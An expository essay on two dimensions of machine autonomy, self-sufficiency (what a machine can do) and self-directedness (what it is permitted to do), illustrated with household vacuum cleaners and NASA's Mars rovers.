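# Self-sufficiency and self-directedness: two dimensions of machine autonomy

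## Two meanings of machine autonomy

Engineers and roboticists often call a machine autonomous if it can do a task without a person running it (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007). The label has been applied to household vacuum cleaners, planetary rovers, missile batteries and, more recently, AI programs that write and run software. It has never had one agreed meaning, and Froese and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition in artificial life or the cognitive sciences.

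The everyday word "autonomous" already has two senses. A French speaker may call a young woman *autonome* when she lives alone for the first time and copes, while an autonomous region is a territory that governs itself. Each may lack the other kind of autonomy, since the young woman's parents may still decide what she studies and the region may import all its electricity. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola, starts from these two uses and calls the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness.

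*Self-sufficiency* is how able a machine is to carry out a given task in a given situation without help. *Self-directedness* is how much authority it has to choose and carry out its actions without outside control.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that fetches a can of soda. To do this alone, the robot has to plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door, recognise the right can and pick it up before its battery runs down. Suppose it can do all of this, but its owner has set it to wait for approval before each movement. It has high self-sufficiency and very little self-directedness. Now suppose the owner of a second robot switches it on and leaves for work, but the robot cannot open refrigerators. It has high self-directedness, because nobody controls it, but too little self-sufficiency to fetch the soda.

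So a machine can be self-sufficient without being self-directed, or the reverse. In practice the two affect each other, because people tend to give a machine more freedom once they trust its competence and to take freedom away when a mistake would have serious consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues speak of a balance between the two, and a mismatch in either direction causes its own problems.

### Where the distinction comes from

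Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at IHMC set out the two dimensions in *Dimensions of adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction* (2004), a chapter in a book on computational autonomy. They called self-sufficiency the descriptive dimension, since it describes what a machine is able to do, and self-directedness the prescriptive one, since it depends on what somebody allows the machine to do. The group was then building KAoS, a software framework for governing agents through policies, which are explicit rules, separate from the machine's own code, that permit, forbid or require an action. People who write such rules have a practical reason to distinguish what a machine can do from what it may do, because there is little point in forbidding something it cannot do.

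*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010), which has the same main title as the later article, adopted the two terms expressly to avoid the ambiguity of "autonomy". *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) presented the distinction in a magazine on intelligent systems, which published the "Seven Deadly Myths" two years later.

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, drew a similar distinction earlier, and the 2010 paper credits him with it. IHMC's self-sufficiency corresponds to his *independence*, and self-directedness to his *autonomy of delegation*, roughly the leeway an agent has in work that another agent has given it. The match is imperfect because Castelfranchi treats both as forms of social autonomy, or autonomy from other agents, whereas IHMC defines self-sufficiency in terms of coping with a task, whether or not other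 agents are present.

Castelfranchi's approach also allows more than two dimensions of autonomy. He argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is relational, and he tied it to its opposite, dependence, in *Founding Agents Autonomy on Dependence Theory* (2000). According to *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004), an agent is autonomous or dependent with respect to a particular resource that it needs for a particular goal. In a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, Castelfranchi therefore counts "any needed resource or power" in the loop between an agent's perception and its action as a possible further dimension. He listed eleven for one standard agent architecture, including information, know-how, planning, motivation and skill. The soda robot might have all the skill it needs and still depend on its owner to learn which shelf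 the cans are on.

On this view, two dimensions are a coarse summary. Bradshaw and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend describing autonomous systems "at least" by these two. A coarse summary is still enough to judge whether one scale can describe autonomy, because if two components don't vary together, adding nine more won't make a single scale sufficient.

### Control, and the things that merely get in the way

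The definition of self-directedness has changed. In 2010 Johnson and colleagues described it as freedom from outside constraints, "whether social or environmental", so a river across a robot's path would reduce the robot's self-directedness just as an order to halt would. In 2011 and 2013 the group wrote of freedom from outside control and left the environment out of the definition. Bradshaw and colleagues still cite, as an example of autonomy understood as self-directedness, work by Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor that covers an agent's independence from its physical environment as well as from its social group. The 2004 chapter instead treats the environment as a limit on which actions are possible.

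The wording matters because treating the river as a loss of freedom counts it twice. A robot that cannot cross water has also lost the ability to finish its task in that situation. The 2010 paper plots ability and authority on perpendicular axes, and there is much less reason to have two axes if a single obstacle moves the robot along both.

The narrower reading is therefore better, and from here on "self-directedness" means freedom from control by people, organisations and other machines, including control through the rules they impose. Rivers, walls and flat batteries affect what is possible and what the machine can do. The 2014 article by Johnson and colleagues supports this reading. It groups knowledge, skills, abilities and resources under "capacity", which it traces to the interaction between a robot and its environment and associates with the descriptive dimension. It associates delegations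 and authority structures with the prescriptive dimension.

Fences are hard to classify under this reading. A fence is a physical object, but someone who puts one up to keep a robot in the yard is controlling the robot, so the fence seems closer to the order to halt than to the river.

### Autonomous at what, and where?

A machine is self-sufficient or self-directed only relative to a particular task and setting. Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. It reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off without help or approval, so it is highly self-sufficient and self-directed at that task, at least until it drifts out of calibration. If the same device is mounted outdoors in Antarctica, it may no longer work properly, although nothing inside it has changed. Its self-directedness is also limited to controlling the boiler. The household chooses the temperature,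 so the thermostat has no self-directedness in deciding how warm the house should be.

Whether a machine counts as autonomous depends on how its task is defined. In the Urban Challenge, a contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, vehicles had to find their way over a set course without a driver. Johnson and colleagues observe that a vehicle that managed this was fully autonomous at that task but might still be far from autonomous at going to the store for groceries. Some of the unsuccessful entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. These could be called semi-autonomous, but they count as fully autonomous if the task is redefined as following an empty road, and virtually any machine would count if its task were made small enough.

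Like "taller", "autonomous" is incomplete on its own, because it leaves out the task and the conditions. Sellers can therefore choose a task that makes their machine look good. The omission also causes accidents. Bradshaw and colleagues warn of software that performs very well without supervision under the conditions its designers expected, then fails badly when those conditions change.

### Joint activity and interdependence

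A thermostat has little need for partners, but a US Navy SEAL relies on them, even though most people would consider him about as autonomous as a worker can be. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that he depends on his team for things no one can do alone, and that the team depends on the wider mission and on other units nearby.

The IHMC researchers call this kind of work *joint activity*, an idea from the linguist Herbert Clark. In joint activity, what one party does depends on what another does, usually in both directions and over a period of time. Clark's example is a musician who plays a piece first as a solo and then as part of a duet. The notes may be the same, but in the duet the musician also has to listen, wait and adjust, which the score doesn't show.

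The 2014 article defines two further terms. An entity is *dependent* when it lacks a capacity it needs to perform an activity competently in a given context. *Interdependence* is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage their dependencies in joint activity.

Johnson and colleagues use a blind person and a guide dog to show how self-sufficiency and self-directedness affect each other. The person cannot see, and the dog makes up for that. But the dog then needs direction about where to go, a need that did not exist before they set out together. Remedying the first dependency creates the second, and each new arrangement can require another.

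Dependencies can be hard or soft. The work cannot proceed without a *hard* dependency, while a *soft* one only offers a chance to do the work better. In the 2010 paper's example, a robot that has to enter a room with one door has a hard dependency on that door. If the room has two doors, its dependency on each is soft, though the example omits that the robot still needs one of them. Many soft dependencies concern information, such as a colleague mentioning that he is running late or that it has started to rain.

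A clearer case is a robot that Terrence Fong described in a 2001 thesis. It could ask a person whether the shapes ahead were rocks, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. It could keep going without an answer, but a good one could improve its decision. So even a self-sufficient agent may have reason to work with someone else. Castelfranchi and Falcone reach the related conclusion that membership in a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by supplying powers and resources.

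### Two claims

The IHMC researchers base two claims on these terms. The first is that no single scale can represent autonomy. They are criticizing ordered lists of levels, especially the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Johnson and colleagues argue that a machine at a given level can look fully autonomous to someone thinking of self-sufficiency and not autonomous at all to someone thinking of self-directedness.

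The value of distinguishing competence from freedom depends on how often the machines people build and use have much of one and little of the other. If the two always rose together, because people never restricted a capable machine or gave freedom to an incapable one, a single number would describe both, and the distinction would be correct but useless.

The second claim is that machines that do more on their own need better coordination with people. Sheridan and Verplank themselves expected that as computers took over some human functions, others would become more demanding and good interaction would matter more. As the guide dog example suggests, automating part of a job redistributes the work and creates new dependencies, since somebody now has to know what the machine is doing and when to step in.

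The 2010 paper describes the same progression in the history of drones. Engineers first worked on getting the aircraft to fly stably and follow waypoints, which is self-sufficiency. The next question was what operators were willing to let it do alone, followed by how several drones could work as a team with their operators. The paper calls interdependence "the critical design feature", while *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls it only "a critical factor", which is easier to defend.

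This second claim is harder to state precisely than the first. Joint activity is interdependent by definition, so it is close to a tautology that machines engaged in it have to coordinate. The claim that this need grows with the machine's ability requires evidence. A machine able to do the whole job might well need no help from people, and Bradshaw and colleagues allow that there are such jobs, for example in industrial manufacturing. The 2010 paper also explicitly limits itself to machines in demanding roles, such as medical assistants and co-workers, and leaves aside those that still have difficulty with basic tasks.

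For the demanding roles, the IHMC group can cite past systems. Military drones, NASA's rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster-inspection robots have all relied on skilled people in crucial positions, and Bradshaw and colleagues hold that this was not merely to make up for what the machines could not yet do. The dispute is over why people are still needed. If the only reason is that the machines fall short, the need should shrink as they improve. But if people are needed because they choose the goals of the work and have to answer for its results, the need will remain as machines become more capable, and may well grow.

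## A household vacuum cleaner: what it can do and what it may do

Testing whether competence and freedom can vary independently requires recording each separately. Bradshaw and colleagues proposed a way to do this in their 2004 chapter, and their comparison of four vacuum cleaners is simple enough to show all of it. A manual vacuum supplies the suction and a person does the rest. The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot that the American company iRobot began selling in 2002, finds its own way around the floor once somebody has switched it on. A fully automatic vacuum would also start by itself. With the fourth kind, the person and the machine share the initiative, so either can propose a cleaning or hand part of the job to the other.

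Unlike the manual vacuum, the Roomba can steer itself, an ability that engineers supplied. The fully automatic machine must also be able to detect that the floor is dirty, and it needs permission to start, which only the household can give. The fourth machine might have exactly the same abilities and permissions as the third, but it differs in who makes the next move. The chapter's title lists this separately, as "mixed-initiative interaction".

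### From potential to achievable actions

The model consists of sets of actions. The widest set, the *potential* actions, contains every action that the people or programs using the model have a description for, regardless of who might carry it out. It can leave out actions that are irrelevant to the rules, so it includes "clean the kitchen" but probably not "turn the left wheel by three degrees".

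*Possible* actions are the potential actions that some actor, not necessarily the vacuum, could carry out in the present situation. Picking a necklace off the carpet is possible if someone in the house can do it. If builders have taken up the kitchen floor, nobody can clean it, so cleaning it is not a possible action.

*Performable* actions are the possible actions that a particular actor is capable of. Capability here includes skill, knowledge, and conditions such as a charged battery. These are the actions that matter for self-sufficiency. Some actions are performable only jointly. For example, a vacuum that cannot climb stairs can clean the landing if somebody carries it up.

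Self-directedness concerns *permitted* actions, which are those that the rules in force let the actor carry out. An actor can be permitted to do something it is unable to do. Before the builders came, for example, the household may have given the vacuum permission to clean the kitchen and never withdrawn it.

Two formulas combine these sets. The sign ∩ stands for the actions that two sets have in common.

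available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

An action is therefore achievable for the vacuum if the situation allows it, the rules allow it and the vacuum is able to do it. Since everything performable is possible, the second formula could be shortened to permitted ∩ performable for a single machine. The intermediate set of available actions is still useful, because somebody could help the vacuum with an action that is available to it but not performable by it.

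Finally, *obligated* actions are those that a rule requires. They should all be achievable, although nothing in the definition guarantees it.

Suppose there are ten possible actions in a house. The vacuum can perform seven of them and has permission for six, four of which it can perform.

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Performable** | Clean the living room; clean the hall; clean the kitchen; return to the dock and recharge | Clean the baby's bedroom; clean the study; run at full suction |
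| **Not performable** | Clean the stairs; empty its own dustbin | Pick up the papers on the study floor |

The household permits six of the ten actions, and the vacuum can do four of those. It is able to do three others but lacks permission, and it has neither the ability nor the permission to deal with the papers on the study floor. A single score for its autonomy, such as four out of ten, would hide the different reasons why the vacuum doesn't do the other six. More permission would add three actions and better engineering would add two, while dealing with the papers would require both.

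The model has three limiting cases. An actor with *absolute freedom* has no rules restricting it, so everything possible is permitted and nothing is obligatory. An actor with *absolute capability* can perform everything possible. *Absolute autonomy* combines the two. With absolute freedom, the invented vacuum would go from four achievable actions to seven, because it would still be unable to perform the other three. With absolute capability, it would have six, because it would still lack permission for four. With both, it could achieve all ten, but it still could not clean a floor that the builders had removed, because that action is not possible.

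The table doesn't show how bad each kind of gap is. The three unused abilities may be no loss, since a household with a sleeping baby has a good reason to keep the vacuum out of the bedroom. The two excess permissions may be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the vacuum attempts what it can't do. Stopping at the top of the stairs only leaves them dusty, but if the vacuum tries to clean them, it falls. The set of performable actions includes only what a machine can do successfully, so anyone using the model to judge risk has to add attempts as separate actions.

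### Four types of rule

The chapter distinguishes four types of policy, which set permissions and obligations. A *positive authorization* allows an action, and a *negative authorization* forbids one, as the chapter's rule against vacuuming after midnight does. A *positive obligation* requires an action, such as cleaning the hall every day. A *negative obligation* waives such a requirement, for example while the family is on holiday.

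Negative authorizations and negative obligations are easy to confuse. A negative authorization forbids the vacuum to clean, whereas a negative obligation means that it need not clean but still may. Waiving the daily cleaning therefore does not change what the vacuum is permitted to do.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the vacuum must clean the hall every day and may not run after midnight, but a power cut has left its battery flat until 11:50 p.m. Cleaning the hall takes twenty minutes, so the vacuum cannot finish without breaking the midnight rule. Somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or be there to waive one of them.

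A programmer could avoid such trouble by treating forbidden actions as impossible. After midnight, the vacuum's software would contain no action called "vacuum", so there would be no midnight rule to follow. *APIA* (2021), which describes a design for software agents that take account of policies, criticises earlier agents of this kind. They either ignored policies or, if their designers had represented forbidden actions as impossible, obeyed even where obedience did harm. *APIA* gives the agent's controller more options, including a setting that makes the agent prefer plans that certainly comply with the rules over plans that only possibly do.

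If someone drops a glass at half past twelve, when the vacuum is not allowed to run, the owner may want it to request permission for an exception. It can do this only if its software records cleaning at that hour as forbidden. If the software records cleaning as impossible, the vacuum has no reason to request permission, and a message that it is unable to clean might lead the owner to look for a fault. An inability is also more reliable than a prohibition, because a machine can break a rule.

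### Four ways to adjust autonomy

An owner who wants the vacuum to do more, or less, can change its permissions, its obligations, its possibilities or its capabilities.

Permissions are usually the easiest change to make. If the baby is away for the weekend and the owner opens the bedroom and lifts the limit on suction, the number of achievable actions rises from four to six. Withdrawing permission for the stairs leaves the number at four because the vacuum could not clean them anyway, but it is still sensible if the vacuum might try.

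The owner can also add or remove obligations. The owner might require the vacuum to send a message before it enters each room, or might drop the requirement to clean the hall daily when the vacuum has too much else to do. These changes affect how the vacuum spends its time, but not the ten entries in the table.

The builders add a possibility when they finish the kitchen floor. Removing a possibility can restrain the vacuum cleaner, and more dependably than a rule. The owner might shut the study door, for example, although strictly speaking this removes a capability, since cleaning the study remains possible for anyone who can open the door. The shut door is as hard to classify as the fence around the yard.

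Capabilities change when engineers improve the machine or when someone helps it. A dock that empties the dustbin would raise the number of achievable actions from four to five, since the vacuum already has permission to empty it. An arm for picking up papers would be more impressive engineering, but it would add no achievable action because the vacuum lacks permission to pick up papers. The vacuum would have eight abilities instead of seven but still only four achievable actions, so its unused abilities would rise from three to four. Improving a machine's abilities can therefore widen the gap between what it can do and what it does, at least until somebody changes the rules.

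This leaves open who should make the adjustments, and when. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003), in *Autonomy*, suggest that perhaps the major immediate problem with adjustable autonomy is recognising when an adjustment is due. Someone could monitor the machine's performance, but would have to decide how often to check. Or the machine could decide for itself when to give up some independence and ask for help, but it would have to judge its own limits. They compare this to an employer who supervises a new employee and allows more latitude as trust grows. A household could do the same by watching the vacuum's first few runs to see how it copes with the furniture as arranged that week.

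Luck and colleagues also report a numerical measure of shared control from Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin. An agent that makes its decisions alone has complete autonomy, one that only follows commands has none, and one that shares its decisions has less autonomy the more agents take part. The measure suits the vacuum that shares the initiative with its owner, but it covers only the decision. The vacuum and its owner could have an equal say about when to clean the stairs even though the vacuum cannot clean them.

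### Can one vacuum be more autonomous than another?

One vacuum is clearly more self-sufficient than another if it can do everything the other can and something else besides, because its set of performable actions then contains the other's. But if one vacuum can clean the living room, the hall and the kitchen, and another can clean the living room and climb the stairs, neither set contains the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering *partial* because it leaves some pairs unranked.

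The same is true of permissions. One vacuum might be allowed to run at any hour but only in the kitchen, and another to go anywhere but only between noon and two. There is no fact about which has more freedom until someone specifies what the freedom is for.

Pairs of vacuums in which neither can do everything the other can are common. With ten possible actions, there are 1,024 sets of actions a vacuum might be able to perform, including the empty set. If every set in a ranking has to contain the one below it, the longest ranking has only 11 places, since each step up must add at least one action. If two of the 1,024 sets are drawn at random, the chance that one contains the other, or that they are the same, is 2 × (3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The share of comparable pairs among real vacuums must be higher, because their abilities are not random and a newer model often does everything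 the older one did. But the machines people most want to compare tend to be rival designs with different strengths.

Counting the actions doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on how finely someone has divided up the work. The first vacuum can perform three actions and the second two. But if the list had a single entry, "clean the ground floor", in place of the three rooms, they would tie at one each, since the first could clean the whole floor and the second only the stairs. Weighting the actions by importance would help, but the weights would then come from the household, and a family in a bungalow would give the stairs zero weight.

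This affects any diagram with one axis for self-sufficiency and another for self-directedness, each running from "low" to "high", including the one in the 2010 paper by Johnson and colleagues. A point on such a diagram summarises a judgement about which actions count and how much. That is acceptable when the task is fixed, as with the soda robot, which only has to fetch the can. It is also acceptable when comparing one machine before and after an adjustment that only adds or only removes actions, because one set of actions then contains the other. When the diagram compares two different machines doing different work, one may be placed higher only because whoever drew the diagram considers stairs important.

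This difficulty is awkward for the IHMC researchers, who criticize ten-level scales for forcing different things into one order. The set model shows that each of their own two dimensions has the same problem on a smaller scale. They can reply that two rough orderings still preserve the difference between what a machine can do and what it may do, which a single ordering loses. In the invented example, the table shows why an action is out of reach, even though no one can say whether seven abilities are "high".

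### How rules use up ability

An obligation can move a machine along both dimensions at once, although drawing the axes at right angles also suggests that it can move along one without the other. Suppose, in another invented case, that a battery lasts 90 minutes and each room takes 20. The vacuum can clean four rooms on one charge, with ten minutes to spare. The owner then requires it to stop before each room, send a picture and wait for approval, which takes five minutes with the motors idling. Each room now takes 25 minutes and four would take 100, so the vacuum can clean only three rooms on a charge, a quarter fewer than before.

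The sets don't show this loss very well. Cleaning any one of the four rooms is still possible, permitted and performable, so all four actions remain on the achievable list. Only the combination has become unachievable. To show that, the list would need an entry for "clean all four rooms on one charge" and one for every other combination that anyone cared about.

Obligations also reduce freedom in a way that the formulas miss. A vacuum that has to spend every charged minute cleaning the hall may keep all its other permissions but never have time to use them. Its set of permitted actions is then as large as before, so that set alone would overstate how free the machine is. The prescriptive dimension therefore has to include obligations as well as permissions, as it does in Bradshaw and colleagues' account.

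Permissions can also add to ability. If the household lets the vacuum use its camera and keep a map of the rooms, it may be able to avoid chair legs that it used to get stuck on. People who forbid the camera for privacy then have a vacuum that gets stuck more often.

### Where do the machine's own goals belong?

The discussion so far does not depend on where the vacuum's goals come from, but Luck and colleagues treat the ability to generate one's own goals as the defining characteristic of autonomy. They consider autonomy absolute, because an agent either has this ability or lacks it. In their view, depending on others to reach a goal does not make an agent less autonomous.

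Their account rests on a formal framework called SMART, which classifies things by what they have. An *object* has attributes and abilities. An *agent* is an object with goals, which may come from someone else. When a person cuts a steak with a knife, the knife counts as the person's agent, even though it has no goal of its own. An *autonomous agent* also has motivations, from which it generates goals. In one of their examples, greed is a motivation because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about, but it can produce the goal of robbing a bank.

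By this classification the manual vacuum, like the knife, is an agent while somebody pushes it, and the Roomba is an agent serving its owner's goal of a clean floor. Whether any vacuum is autonomous depends on what counts as a motivation. In a simple version of the framework, each motivation has a kind, a numerical strength and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or variable. The agent acts on a motivation when its strength passes a threshold. Luck and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to give robots a "hunger" for maintaining their battery levels, and they would call a riveting robot autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement. A vacuum seems to meet the formal condition if its "hunger" rises as its battery drains, until it generates the goal of returning to the dock. If so, the condition is much easier to meet than the phrase "its own goals" suggests.

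The philosopher Michael Wheeler sets a more demanding standard in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI. He starts from three aspects of control that Margaret Boden identified: how far a machine's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms emerge from within the system, and how far the machine can reflect on them and change them. Each comes in degrees, so autonomy does too. A vacuum that learns the layout of a house would have some of the first and probably none of the third. Wheeler thinks that even a machine with a high degree of all three would not be fully autonomous unless it could also form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience, and no vacuum has a life-plan.

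The 2004 chapter classifies the view of Luck and colleagues under self-sufficiency. One argument for this is that a machine generates goals with its own internal equipment, and an owner cannot give it this ability merely by granting permission. But Luck and colleagues derive autonomy from the Greek for self-government, link it with choice and expressly distinguish it from independence, which is much closer to what IHMC means by self-sufficiency. A vacuum that sets its own goals but needs someone to open every door would be fully autonomous by their definition and have rather little self-sufficiency.

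The chapter's hypothetical example of a vacuum that hires itself out helps to separate what a vacuum can do from what it may do. Suppose it notices that the neighbours' floors are dirty and offers to clean them for a fee, a goal its owner never gave it. To act on this goal, the vacuum needs several abilities, including the ability to think up the scheme. It also needs the freedom to leave the house and make agreements, or at least an owner who hasn't forbidden it. If the owner forbids it, the vacuum can still think up the scheme but may not carry it out.

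In the model, adopting and pursuing a new goal is an action like any other, which a machine may or may not be able or permitted to perform. Self-generated goals therefore belong in both dimensions. Luck and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe autonomy as freedom of will and add that it includes the ability to exercise that will. If only one dimension can be chosen, self-directedness seems the better fit. Many ordinary vacuums could clean the neighbours' floors if somebody carried them over, but the hired-out vacuum is remarkable because it decides what its work is for.

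The fit is still imperfect, because others can grant and take back self-directedness in IHMC's sense. Suppose the vacuum accepts a job that requires it to follow the neighbour's every instruction. Its self-directedness falls at once, but Luck and colleagues would consider it as autonomous as before, because it chose to submit for its own reasons. On their strong view, nobody can control autonomy from outside, by definition, although a designer can choose motivations that guide the agent from within.

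That last option reveals a gap in the set model, which describes the limits within which a machine acts but not how it chooses among the actions that remain. Two vacuums with the same abilities, permissions and four achievable actions can behave quite differently. If the designers make one respond strongly to dirt, it cleans every day. If they make the other respond even more strongly to a falling battery, it spends most of its life in the dock. The gap hardly matters for a vacuum, because its choices are few and mundane. It would matter a good deal for a machine with thousands of achievable actions and goals that its owner didn't choose.

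Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy, and warn that autonomy in their strong sense could be very dangerous, for example in the control of missiles. Wheeler distinguishes autonomy that involves self-generated goals from a milder sense, in which a machine is autonomous because people cede control to it within some domain. IHMC's definition of self-directedness is close to this milder sense, and a household cedes such control whenever it switches on the vacuum and goes out.

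### The Kantian objection

Some critics would object to calling a vacuum autonomous in any sense. Two Swedish researchers, Patrik Stensson and Anders Jansson, argue that the word implies qualities technology cannot have. They appeal to Immanuel Kant, who defined autonomy of the will as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself" (quoted in Chiodo, 2022). Its opposite is heteronomy, in which the law comes from outside the will.

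Stensson and Jansson hold that to be autonomous is to have the right to be wrong. A person has this right because they are accountable and understand the values at stake in real life. A vacuum that knocks over a vase has no such right, because nobody holds it to account and it doesn't understand what a vase is worth to anyone. On a Kantian view, the whole prescriptive dimension looks like a scale of heteronomy, since every permission on it is a rule that somebody else has made. Lifting the ban on the bedroom gives the vacuum more room to move but doesn't make it any more self-governing.

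Stensson and Jansson also have a practical worry that loose talk of autonomous technology blurs the roles of people and machines and ultimately reduces human authority. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, reach a related conclusion about machines that operate among people. They argue that no entity should have freedom of action unless it can recognise the same right in others and be open to blame or punishment for undermining it. Machines fail this test, so the argument, taken strictly, would rule out even a vacuum that starts by itself. A household might reasonably hold a machine confined to the carpet to a lower standard than moral agency.

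IHMC has a good reply to the objection to the word "autonomous", which had a political sense long before Kant. Bradshaw and colleagues take their idea of self-directedness from the self-governing region, which belongs to that older tradition. Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, argues more generally that one cannot correct talk of "autonomous robots" by appeal to Kant, because someone could then correct Kant by appeal to Herodotus. Gransche recommends keeping the levels of meaning apart and stopping people from drawing conclusions that depend on confusing them. IHMC's two terms help with this, because neither "can clean the hall" nor "may clean the hall" implies that the vacuum has a will.

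The reply doesn't resolve the worry about authority. Battaglia, who also draws on Kant, separates autonomy as a condition of moral agency from autonomy as a description of what a system can do, and takes this distinction to support the view that machines should not have authority over human life and death, however advanced they become. The set model is consistent with this view. It can record that a machine has permission to do something, but not whether anyone should have given that permission or who is responsible for the result. In the case of the vase, the household gave the vacuum permission and the manufacturer gave it the ability, so any blame has to go to one or the other.

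## Mars rovers: capable machines under close direction

Unlike the household in the last example, which bought its vacuum cleaner from somebody else, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California builds its own Mars rovers. It also writes their software and decides from day to day how much of it to use, so it controls both what the rovers can do and what they are allowed to do. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the early rovers as machines that could do more than NASA let them do. The rovers illustrate one corner of a diagram of the problems that can arise from different combinations of competence and freedom.

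### The four corners

The diagram plots self-sufficiency from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. The bottom left corner, for machines low on both, is labelled *burden* because people have to do or direct most of the machine's work. Reducing that burden is a major reason for building more capable machines.

The bottom right corner is *under-reliance*, in which the machine can competently perform certain actions in the current situation, but human practice or policy prevents it. The top left corner is the opposite error, *over-trust*, in which people let a machine act beyond its competence, as happened with Patriot missile batteries in 2003.

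Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to increase a machine's ability and freedom together, moving up the 45-degree diagonal on a plot of the two. The angle is figurative because the two axes have no common unit.

Even a machine in the top right corner, which is labeled *not well understood*, can cause trouble. David Woods, who co-wrote the article, calls the problem "strong silent automation". The machine is capable and free, but the people around it can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. To solve this, the machine has to make its state and next actions visible and respond to direction when something goes wrong. Adjusting the balance between capability and freedom won't help, because the two are already balanced.

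Bradshaw and colleagues place the early rovers in the under-reliance corner. They say that a sizeable team of engineers "micromanaged" the rovers because NASA did not fully trust the machines' advanced functions and failure would have been very costly. The engineers who drove the rovers have published enough detail to check this account of both the motives and the practice.

### How Spirit and Opportunity drove

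Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, because a radio signal takes between 8 and 42 minutes to make the round trip. Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in January 2004, typically received commands once per Martian day, or *sol*, and carried them out unattended. Their operators chose among several driving modes, which Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) compare in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*.

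In *directed* driving, people studied the latest pictures and specified a path, and the rover followed it. It estimated its position by counting wheel turns and never examined the ground ahead. It could still stop by itself, for example if it tilted too far or a motor stalled.

The second mode, *AutoNav*, let the rover find its own way to a goal that the operators had set. The software took a pair of images, worked out distances from them and divided the ground into squares 20 cm across. It scored each square for slope, roughness and the height of any step, and kept the worst of the three scores. Then it rated dozens of possible short paths for safety and progress towards the goal. The rover drove the best one, and the process started again. If no path was good enough, the drive ended.

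A third function, *visual odometry*, compared successive images to measure how far the rover had really moved. Operators needed it on slopes, where the wheels slipped, but it did not detect obstacles.

These modes differed in speed. Directed driving reached 124 metres an hour. AutoNav covered 36 metres an hour on safe ground and 10 among obstacles. With visual odometry, it covered only 6. The rovers' 20 MHz computer often needed two or three minutes to process one pair of images.

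By May 2005 the rovers had driven more than 2,700 metres with autonomous hazard avoidance. Their combined distance passed 10 km within 21 months of landing, so they had probably driven about a quarter of the early distance this way. The share later fell, and over their whole missions the rovers used AutoNav for about 5 per cent of the distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.

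### Why people planned most of the driving

Mistrust does explain how NASA used an earlier rover. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, was the first spacecraft with onboard autonomous driving. Biesiadecki and colleagues cite the Sojourner team's report that this function was "greatly underused", partly because the operators were generally cautious. This closely matches what Bradshaw and colleagues describe, although they don't say which early rovers they mean.

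Fear of losing the rover explains the choices made for Spirit and Opportunity less well, because directed driving was the riskier mode. If that fear had been the main motive, operators should have preferred AutoNav, which used images to check the ground ahead. They chose directed driving where they could see that the ground was safe, and AutoNav where they couldn't see the ground. On its 109th sol, Spirit had to cross a local horizon 50 metres away into terrain that nobody had pictures of. AutoNav was the only way to go on, and it steered around large rocks. Biesiadecki and colleagues remark that this takes a high degree of confidence in the software. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues go further in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, writing that the twins "were required to use mobile autonomy" for their missions to succeed. These engineers are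 describing their own software, but there is a record of where they used it.

Speed and energy explain much more. Limits on energy and temperature typically left one and a half to two hours of driving per sol. A rover could cover 50 metres in 25 minutes of directed driving and then another 20 metres in an hour of AutoNav. Covering the same 70 metres with AutoNav alone would have taken between two and seven hours. The slower drive also used more energy, because the computer and other electronics drew power throughout. On level ground, operators therefore usually had the rover drive "blind" as far as the pictures allowed, then use AutoNav for the remaining time. On one three-sol drive, Opportunity covered 106 metres blind and 284 with AutoNav.

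This saved time on Mars but required more work on Earth. In the first months, people needed up to ten hours to prepare a drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later, they could often prepare a drive of more than 100 metres in two to four hours. The rovers therefore imposed a heavy burden even though they were fairly capable. This is a weakness of the diagram, which places burden only in the corner where both ability and freedom are low.

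In other places the rovers lacked the ability. AutoNav recognised hazards by their shape, so it could detect rocks but not soft sand. On sol 446 Opportunity's wheels sank more than halfway into a sand ripple, which occupied planners for weeks. People could at least learn from one bad experience. After a rock jammed in one of Spirit's wheels on a slope of loose sand and stones, operators recognised similar ground over 100 sols later and told the rover to stop if it slipped badly. It stopped with two more rocks close to falling into its wheels. Keeping AutoNav away from such ground was not under-reliance, because AutoNav was not competent there.

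The plains are harder to classify. People often drove the rover across ground that AutoNav could have crossed safely, which meets the definition of under-reliance. Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance an error, but this choice took the rover further each day, so it is hard to see as one. As with the Urban Challenge vehicles, whether the machine was capable of the task depends on how the task is stated. AutoNav could cross 70 metres of plain, but often not in one afternoon. The term is more useful if it covers only cases in which holding the machine back makes the result worse.

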